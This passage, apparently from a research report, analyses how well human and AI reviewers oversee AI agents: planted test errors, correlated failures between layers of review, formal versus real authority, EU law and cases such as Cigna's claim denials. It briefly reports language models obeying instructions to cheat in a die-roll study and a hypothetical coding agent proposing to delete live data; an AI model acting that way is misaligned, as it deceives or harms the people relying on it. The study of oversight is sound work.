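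Planted test cases would supply something to report. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or retrain. Yin and colleagues call them sentinel tasks and attach a bonus to them. If a share ρ of tasks contains a planted error and the reviewer earns a bonus b for each one corrected, a reviewer who cares only about the money and the effort will, in the simple case above, choose

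e = ρb,

which does not depend on how often the AI really errs. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 16 units, the reviewer catches 80% of errors. The expected bonus is 0.64 units per task, compared with the 80 units per correct result that the company would otherwise pay at an error rate of 1%.

In simulations on survey and protein data, a method that combined planted errors with a better choice of tasks cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by roughly 70% to 80%. The simulated reviewers behaved exactly as the formula assumes, so the result does not show how real reviewers would respond. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted commands can measure attention, but not that they improve it, because the testers did not know to expect them.

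Bainbridge warned against a similar proposal, which was to raise the rate of failures artificially to keep operators alert. She thought operators would then stop trusting the system, and cited a study in which they made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work. A reviewer who knows that some errors are planted has less reason to think badly of the AI, but still has to treat each one as real. That extra suspicion may be justified for commands that could delete live data, but for routine edits it would use up most of the time the agent saves. The planted errors must also look genuine, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI has made before.

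In Skitka's experiment, telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of false instructions students obeyed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it did not help them notice events that the aid had failed to announce. This is discouraging for the EU AI Act, under which overseers are expected to remain aware of automation bias, because awareness may make people question a machine's instructions without making them look for events it misses.

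The evidence for giving reviewers fewer, larger decisions is indirect. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them, but a fair test would hide a dangerous step in a plan and count how many users noticed it. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of patent examiners that gives some further support. When promotions left examiners less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were on average less likely to be valid.

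Naito's own contribution is a model of what happens as the work grows. Proper review is possible only while

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items, L the time each needs and C the reviewers' total time. If the load grows by 30% a year and the number of reviewers stays fixed, doubling that number postpones the point of overload by only 2.6 years. Limiting what enters review can postpone it for much longer. Naito has in mind patent offices and scientific journals, which cannot control how much people submit, and the growth rates are assumptions. A company that decides how many agents to run is better placed to set such a limit, either by running fewer agents or by sending fewer of their actions to a person.

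The half-hour limit on vigilance is a reason for breaks and rotation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, along with sharing long tasks between shifts, but they did not test these measures. Rest alone would probably not improve approvals much, because testers in Anthropic's data approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. There is a better case for rotation as a way to preserve skill. Bainbridge wanted operators to control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or to practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A developer could similarly write some code each week without the agent.

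A company can also try to make the work less tedious. Faas and colleagues followed university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. The researchers then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the task more stimulating, and a feature for sharing examples, which gave them a sense of working together. The study recorded how the tutors felt about the work, but not how many of the assistant's errors they found. After the changes, the tutors still doubted whether their feedback mattered. The lecturer had let it change the assistant only once, so the new interface could show them little effect.

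## Do people catch the errors that machines miss?

A developer who reads every command carefully adds little protection if the commands that fool the AI also fool people. Multiplying miss rates assumes that the second layer catches errors the first layer missed as often as it catches other errors. This assumption failed for Sagan's engines because one could destroy another, but it can also fail for layers that never affect each other.

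### Hard cases

Layers that never communicate can fail together because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analysed this for a method in which separate programmers write several versions of a program and a majority vote decides the output. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose versions would fail on input x. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

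E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the rate that independence predicts. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs. Variance is never negative, so the joint failure rate is at least as high as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose half of all harmful commands are easy to recognise and half are hard, and that every layer misses 5% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones:

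| Harmful commands | One layer misses | Two layers both miss | Three layers all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| Hard half | 75% | 56.25% | 42.19% |
| All | 40% | 28.25% | 21.10% |
| All, if misses were independent | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |

A harmful command that gets past the first layer is probably hard to catch, so the second layer catches only 29% of the commands that the first missed, although it catches 60% of harmful commands overall. Even ten layers would let through 2.8% of harmful commands, compared with 0.01% if their misses were independent.

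Majority voting can even raise the miss rate. Three reviewers who block a command when at least two of them object would miss 0.7% of the easy commands but 84% of the hard ones, because most reviewers get the hard ones wrong. Their overall miss rate would be 42.6%, slightly higher than a single reviewer's. Sah and Stiglitz's result that large groups can approach perfect decisions requires reviewers who do better than chance, and these reviewers do so on average but not on the hard commands.

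The problem also affects reliable components. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, each program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the differences in difficulty they assumed between inputs, the vote would need seventeen programs to reach that level.

### Independently written programs

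Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

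Six of the programs never failed, and the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When the researchers asked the students which parts had been most difficult, their answers were surprisingly similar, which may explain the shared mistakes. It is also possible that testing had already removed the more unusual mistakes and left the common ones. That would be a warning for any company with several layers of review, because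 the last reviewer would receive only the errors that everyone before had missed.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the first tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Redundancy still helped, reducing failures from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, such a group would have had fewer than one failure in a million tests.

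### Common origins

Any two reviewers may miss the same error because it is hard to catch, but AI models may also fail together because developers train them on similar data and by similar methods. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, it achieved less than 30%. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

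Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

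Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The difference is not all error, because some applicants deserve to be rejected everywhere. But an applicant whom one model underrates cannot count on another model to rate them higher.

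Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether this similarity grows as models improve. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the researchers started from a measure that corrects for accuracy:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here, two models count as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they agreed on 91%, k would be 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models favor and how confident they are. Across 130 models, those with higher accuracy made more similar mistakes, and differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend.

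Similarity also affects how models judge each other. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a more capable model from another family. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the more capable model 51%. Judge models favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A company that uses one model to write code and a related one to review it should therefore expect the reviewer to be too lenient.

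More reviewers of the same kind cannot make up for this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The questions were ambiguous, though, and the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable interpretations.

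A panel also cannot choose a right answer that none of its members gives. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models in a test were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so checking reviewers two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, and models have improved quickly at mathematics since.

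A majority vote among models can be wrong even when one of them has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A person who could tell which model was right could correct many of the vote's errors.

### Shared information

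Reviewers with nothing else in common can miss the same errors if they see the same incomplete evidence. Zietsman (2026) argues that an AI reviewer that sees only the code can check whether it is internally consistent, but not whether it does what its owner wanted. Using a model from another company does not supply that missing information.

Zietsman planted one bug in each of several short functions and had models review each function five times. A Claude model found textbook bugs every time. Results varied much more when the code broke a specialist convention that the models had not been given. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught this bug in all five reviews, while Claude and an OpenAI model missed it every time. Claude also described the swapped values as the official ones. None of the four models tested detected a violation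 of a rule about which medical code may serve as the main diagnosis.

Automated tests based on written requirements caught every bug, but the comparison was unfair because the person who wrote the tests knew where the bugs were. The experiments were also tiny. In the first version of one experiment, comments in the code happened to state the correct convention, and Zietsman had to remove them because the reviewer could learn from them what the code should do. This accident is more informative than the comparison, and the lesson for a real company is to include that information.

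Reviewers can make the same errors for different reasons, and the remedies differ. Using a second company's model may help when the errors come from a common origin, but when neither reviewer has seen a rule, they need access to it. At the coding company, the team lead adds little independent checking by reading the agent's summary after the developer has read it. She could instead look at the files the agent changed, or ask the finance department which tax rate applies.

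### Are people different enough from models?

People might be suitable independent reviewers of AI systems, since Radpour (2026) calls the ways in which these systems fail "entirely distinct" from the ways in which people fail. Ghanem (2026) is more cautious. People learn from the same textbooks and copy each other's habits, and Knight and Leveson's students show the result. But Ghanem points out that what matters is whether the reviewer tends to overlook the same cases that the AI gets wrong, rather than whether people resemble each other.

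Ghanem expresses this by extending Eckhardt and Lee's formula to two different participants. If b(x) is the chance that the AI makes an error on case x, and t(x) is the chance that the reviewer overlooks it, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both layers. It can also be negative, in which case the pair misses fewer errors than two independent layers would. Suppose a second layer missed 75% of the commands that were easy for the first layer, but only 5% of those that were hard for it. Each layer would still miss 40% overall, but together they would miss only 3.75%, compared with 16% under independence.

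As evidence that people and models find different cases hard, Ghanem cites research on images altered to deceive AI classifiers. These images can fool models almost completely, but they affect people only under severe time pressure, and then much less. The research is good evidence about deliberate attacks but weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes, since a developer who has never studied aviation rules is as likely as the agent to accept the wrong fuel reserve.

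People seem to differ from each other more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Kohli reports that human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, while the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. These figures support using several people with different backgrounds, but they do not measure how far a person's errors overlap with a model's.

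To measure that overlap, Ghanem proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher one means that the two tend to fail together. The ratio is 28.25/16, or about 1.8, for the easy and hard commands above. It is about 1.1 in Anthropic's experiment, where people caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. The lower ratio is weak evidence of independence, because a reviewer who approves everything would score exactly 1, and people in the experiment missed so many commands that their ratio could not have exceeded 1.16.

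A badly organised review can destroy whatever independence people start with. Ghanem points to an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. They had read the assistant's suggestions and adopted its assumptions. A developer who reads an agent's explanation before its command may adopt the agent's assumptions too. Anthropic withholds these explanations from its classifier for a similar reason.

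As a remedy, Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Earlier research found that this kind of design reduces overreliance. But it also gives up much of the time the machine could save, and the law students in Worledge and colleagues' study became both faster and more accurate when they saw the assistant's recommendations as they worked. Judging first makes most sense for a few serious decisions, such as a change to the code that handles logins. Ghanem hypothesises that judging first makes reviewers more independent, and suggests testing this by having some reviewers judge before they see the machine's verdict and others after.

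### Is the pair better than its better member?

Radpour cites clinical studies in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. Because the comparison was with clinicians working alone, it shows that the AI helped the clinicians but not whether the clinicians improved on the AI's own results. Testing that requires a comparison with the AI alone, which might have done better than clinicians with or without it.

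*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better than the AI at the task, and to underperform it when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, and results were more favourable when they created something, such as a text.

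A likely reason is that people cannot reliably tell when to defer to the AI. If the AI is right more often than they are, most of the answers they overrule may be correct. The experiments used much weaker AI systems than today's. If the pattern still holds, better AI makes the problem worse, because people outperform it on fewer tasks.

Later results do not clearly overturn it. Neither the law students' small lead over their assistant nor the Swedish mammography trial shows that adding a person improves on a capable machine. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a more promising arrangement in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks this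 has improved accuracy, probably because people decide only when the machine is unsure and cannot choose answers the machine has good reason to exclude.

A safety layer can also be worth having even if it lowers average accuracy. In many of the pooled experiments, a person could replace a right answer with a wrong one. But a developer who can only block commands that the classifier has allowed cannot let through more harmful commands than the classifier does alone, as long as nobody loosens the classifier because the developer is there. The developer can add errors only by blocking good commands, which can be acceptable if letting a harmful one through would delete live data.

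People might add most where a decision depends on values. Sterz and colleagues note the hope that human overseers will take better account of ethics and social norms than AI does. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested a version of this hope in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

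The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Choices made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the participants' own biases still affected those choices. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI.

These were experimental decisions, and people may take more care with real applicants. But the result is what one would expect from shared information, because bias is as hard to see in a single application as it was in a single proposal from the loan-servicing agent. In this experiment, correcting the AI improved fairness more than asking people to oversee it did.

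### Measuring what a layer adds

A reviewer's overall catch rate is a poor guide to what the reviewer adds, because it includes errors that the previous layer would have stopped anyway. A better measure is the share of the previous layer's misses that the new layer catches, less the errors it introduces. To subtract one from the other, a company has to decide how serious they are relative to each other:

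added value = s − w · n/m,

where m is the number of errors the previous layer missed, s is the share of them that the new layer catches, n is the number of new errors it introduces, and w is the harm of an introduced error as a fraction of the harm of a missed one. The new layer is worth having, before counting its cost, if the result is positive.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 commands are harmful. At the rate in Anthropic's test, the classifier misses 11 of them, and a developer who performs like the testers would catch 5% of those 11, or about 0.6 on average. If we assume the developer also blocks 1% of the good commands by mistake, that adds 99 errors. The developer then adds value only if a missed harmful command does at least 170 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked good one. Even occasional mistakes on good commands can therefore outweigh a small number of catches. For a developer who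 caught half of the classifier's misses, the harm would need to be only 18 times as great.

A test of whether people catch the errors machines miss has to use errors that got past the previous layer. Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands in general more than twice as often as those the classifier missed, so planting random harmful commands would have overstated their usefulness. But a good first layer leaves few misses to test with. Even in Anthropic's large experiment, the classifier missed so few commands that the testers' true catch rate on them could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

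Ghanem recommends measuring each type of fault separately, since a reviewer may be good at finding the AI's memory errors but share its blind spots about who should have access to what. A company should repeat the measurements whenever it changes the model, and keep the test cases secret so that nobody can prepare for them. The tests also need to include harmless commands, because otherwise a reviewer who blocked everything would get a perfect score.

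## Does the person in charge have the knowledge and power to decide?

A company can give someone the final say over an AI system but little influence over what it does. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

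### How a busy principal loses control

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has the right to choose a project and a subordinate looks for good ones. The projects all look alike until somebody investigates. The principal learns what they are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and either can raise the probability by working harder. A principal who knows the projects picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows them, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, since she expects to gain something from it and might choose worse on her own. If neither knows, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore decides in effect in

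(1 − E) · e

of cases. With E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, that is 72%. The principal decides in 20%, and in the other 8% nobody acts. She had the right to overrule him every time.

How much the principal learns depends on how many subordinates she has. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, and let α be the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. With m identical subordinates, she investigates each one's projects until

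(1 − αe) · B = g′(mE),

where g′ is the cost of a little more attention. The left side does not contain m. If e stays the same, she therefore spends the same total attention however many subordinates she has, and each gets a smaller share. Suppose a developer with one coding agent would learn enough to judge 80% of its proposals, and the agent has the information it needs 90% of the time:

| Coding agents per developer | Developer decides | Coding agent decides in effect | Neither knows enough |
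|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 2 | 40% | 54% | 6% |
| 4 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| 12 | 7% | 84% | 9% |

The developer's formal authority is the same in every row. The formula also implies that people in charge investigate less when the subordinate is well informed and shares their aims, so real authority can pass to a good AI system without anyone deciding to transfer it. Aghion and Tirole show separately that people in charge give urgent decisions only a cursory check.

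Accepting a proposal without checking it is the best choice in this model, but only because of two assumptions that a coding agent may break. The first is that a subordinate who knows nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. A coding agent may instead guess which database is the test copy and propose deleting it. The second is that the principal gains on average from the subordinate's proposals. If 1% of commands are harmful, approving them all unchecked is worthwhile only if a harmful command does less than 99 times as much harm as a good one does good. That may be true of edits to a draft, but a developer who doesn't understand a command to delete live data is better off refusing it.

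### When giving authority away pays

Delegating formal authority costs the principal something only when both sides know the projects and prefer different ones. Take the earlier figures and suppose that the subordinate's favourite is worth 80% as much to the principal as her own. If she keeps the right to decide, she can expect

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.776

of her favourite's value. If she gives the right away and nobody behaves differently, she can expect

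0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

But Aghion and Tirole expect people to behave differently. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate, because his work will not be wasted. If e rises to 0.97 while E falls to 0.1, the principal can expect 0.779, slightly more than before, and she also spends less effort.

This argument for delegation is stronger for people than for software. The manager may get better work from a team lead whose decisions he promises to respect, but a coding agent has no obvious reason to investigate more carefully when nobody can overrule it. With AI, the gain has to come mainly from freeing people's attention for other work. Aghion and Tirole also recommend delegating decisions that matter little to the principal or on which she can trust the subordinate. This advice applies more easily to AI, and supporters of the third position propose something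 similar for routine commands.

They also describe an intermediate arrangement called contingent delegation. The subordinate starts work without approval. The principal can stop it later, but stopping causes some loss, so she intervenes only when she expects a greater loss from letting the work continue. The team lead is in this position when she watches the agents and can halt them. If halting one means hours of repairs to half-moved billing records, she will tolerate mistakes that the developer would have refused at the start.

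### Several superiors and friendly supervisors

Adding a second principal may not produce a better-informed decision. Aghion and Tirole consider several owners who want the same thing and split the benefit equally. Each has less reason to investigate, because the others receive most of the gain and may investigate anyway. Suppose the burden of attention rises with its square, and a single reviewer would know enough 80% of the time. Two reviewers who split the benefit would then each know enough about 29% of the time, and at least one of them would in 49% of cases. This is social loafing, but it needs no psychological explanation, since both reviewers respond sensibly to their incentives. The result depends on how the burden grows, however. If a little attention is easy and more is prohibitively difficult, two reviewers learn more between them than one.

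A supervisor may also know what is wrong and keep quiet. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) analyses an employer who relies on a supervisor to report on a worker. When the supervisor finds evidence that would hurt the worker, the two can gain by hiding it and sharing the benefit. The employer can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for such evidence at least as much as the worker could for hiding it, which makes honest supervision more expensive.

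No money has to change hands. If the company judges both the developer and the team lead by how quickly they release features, the lead has a reason to overlook approvals he gave without reading, and the developer has a reason not to mention that she seldom looks at her screen. The manager then receives a clean report from two layers that have stopped checking. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the principal's may withhold information that would help her investigate, because he fears how she would use it.

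### Four conditions for effective oversight

Authority and information are not enough if the person is exhausted or wants something else. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. Causal power means being able to change the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, and fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. The people at the coding company each meet some of them:

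| Condition | Developer | Team lead | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can refuse a command, unless an earlier permanent approval covers it | Can halt an agent but may not be able to undo what it has done | Can change the limits but cannot stop a single command |
| Epistemic access | Sees the command but perhaps not everything it will affect | Sees a dozen agents, each briefly | Sees monthly totals |
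| Self-control | Weakens as requests accumulate | Weakens when nothing happens for a long time | Seldom a difficulty, since he has time to think |
| Fitting intentions | Also wants to finish the bug fix | Depends on how the company judges her | Depends on whether he answers for harm as well as cost |

Nobody in the table is clearly effective in all four respects. One person's strength can sometimes make up for another's weakness, as when the manager blocks access to live data so that a tired developer cannot approve deleting it. But if the developer understands the danger and only the team lead can halt the agent, the developer has to tell her in time to protect the company.

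Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions system need different kinds of intervention. This vagueness makes it easy for a company to declare its own arrangement sufficient. Their account is most useful for finding what an arrangement lacks. They distinguish a real option from a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work. They also explain why a remedy can backfire. Reviewers who must write a report each time they overrule a system may become more attentive, or they may stop overruling it.

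Reviewers may also accept a recommendation because they fear the consequences of overruling it if it later proves right, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Suppose a reviewer is 70% sure that the system is wrong. If both mistakes are equally harmful, overruling it is the better decision. But if the employer punishes a mistaken override more than about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) as severely as a mistaken acceptance, the reviewer is personally safer accepting the recommendation.

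The guidance describes public programmes that failed to meet different conditions for effective oversight. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In Poland, an algorithm used from 2014 to 2019 sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Employment advisers were formally allowed to overrule it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

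Intentions were the main problem in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had the power and understanding to stop wrong notices, but management set targets that rewarded them for how many they processed. More training in how the system worked would not have removed that incentive.

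### What European law requires of the reviewer

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans solely automated decisions with serious effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

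The article does not define how much a human must do for a decision to stop being "solely" automated. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities said that a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. They rejected token involvement by someone who routinely applies the machine's result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case in December 2023, holding that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The court looked at what in effect determined the outcome, even though the lender had the formal authority to decide.

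Legislators are revising the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that member states had agreed on a position on simplifying data protection rules. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU institutions will negotiate next. The existing Article 22 remains in force in the meantime.

In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The organisation therefore has a duty to act even when the individual reviewer can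 only correct single outputs.

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended Act, and its wording on the reviewer's qualifications is unchanged, so the 2026 amendments delayed this duty without weakening it. Like Article 14, the duty will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one technical standard supporting the high-risk rules, on quality management, has been published and that the rest are still in development.

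Both laws therefore require authority and competence, and the AI Act adds training and support. Neither sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of systems per reviewer, although the model suggests that workload can determine who has real authority. "Necessary support" could be read to include enough time. The legal tests also largely omit reviewers' intentions, except where training can shape them. The EDPS fills some of these gaps in guidance that it says is not a legal interpretation. It asks organisations to give reviewers enough time and protect them from reprisals for overruling the system. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants the organisation to presume that the system is deciding by itself.

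### Sixty thousand denials a month

The American health insurer Cigna shows how much formal and real authority can differ. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether the test or treatment in each claim was on the company's list of those acceptable for the diagnosis. If it was not, a company doctor signed the denial without opening the patient's file.

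According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. The doctors had expertise from their medical training and formal authority to approve any claim, but at that speed E was close to zero.

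Cigna disputed the report. It called PxDx a simple tool for paying doctors faster for common, relatively inexpensive procedures, and said the tool did not use AI. It also pointed out that the review happened after treatment, so it did not prevent anyone from receiving care. These replies are relevant to how much harm the system did, though a patient whose claim fails may still have to pay the bill. They do not show that the doctors exercised any judgement on individual claims.

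A better defence would be that doctors had exercised their judgement earlier, when they decided which diagnoses justified which tests. Cigna could then have described them as over the loop and shown how often the list was wrong. But signing each denial suggested that they had reviewed each case individually. Appeals were also a poor check on errors, because Cigna had expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

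Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including the argument that Cigna's insurance plans had promised a decision by a medical director. The judge did not decide whether the reviews were unlawful.

### Who takes the blame

A person with formal authority is easy to blame when something goes wrong, even if they had limited control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

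The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits the idea. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had restricted its car's emergency braking. But an attentive operator would probably have had a few seconds to react, so she had some control. Sterz and colleagues' account allows several people to be responsible for the same risk if each had enough power, knowledge and self-control to reduce it. It also implies that someone who lacked one of these through no fault of their own is not responsible for failing to prevent the harm.

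Aghion and Tirole reach a similar view of liability from economics. They describe a growing opinion among legal specialists that a superior's liability for harm done by subordinates should depend on real authority. Directors who oversee a few activities should then bear more liability than directors who oversee many. On its own, this rule could let a company reduce its reviewers' liability by giving them more than they could check, so responsibility has to move to whoever set the workload. At the coding company, a developer who approves a harmful command while supervising twelve agents should answer for less than the manager who assigned them.

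The EDPS argues against scapegoating a controller who misses a critical alert, on the practical grounds that investigators learn more by asking why there were so many alerts than by asking why the controller failed to respond. Gaube and colleagues regard responsibility without the ability to prevent harm as the most serious result of badly designed oversight, because it creates an illusion of control. Such responsibility also weakens the incentive to fix the system, as Green argued about government algorithms, since the organisation can replace the reviewer instead.

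### Vague instructions and dishonest results

People in charge may also prefer not to know exactly how the system reaches their goals. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues investigated this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the main task, participants saw a series of die rolls and could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

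About 95% of participants who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. When they had to write explicit rules for what it should report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they only set a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, more than 84% chose some dishonesty. Participants who trained the machine by selecting example data also cheated more than those who wrote rules. The pattern appeared whether delegation was compulsory or optional. Participants probably found it easier to ask for profit than to write an explicit instruction to lie.

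This result is a concern for the third position, which moves people from deciding on single actions to setting goals and limits. A manager who tells coding agents to "maximise completed tasks" never has to tell them to skip the tests. The experiment is weaker evidence against setting limits, because a rule such as "never release untested code" resembles the explicit rules under which most people stayed honest. The stakes were also small, and the lies hurt no colleague or customer, so the percentages may not apply to a workplace.

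In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a large language model. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to. But the models were far more likely than people to obey when told to cheat fully, even though the people would have earned money by complying. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' obedience but usually did not eliminate it. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, the result shows that a human layer can do more than catch errors, because an employee may refuse an improper order. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending study, however, professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

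### Who oversees the overseers?

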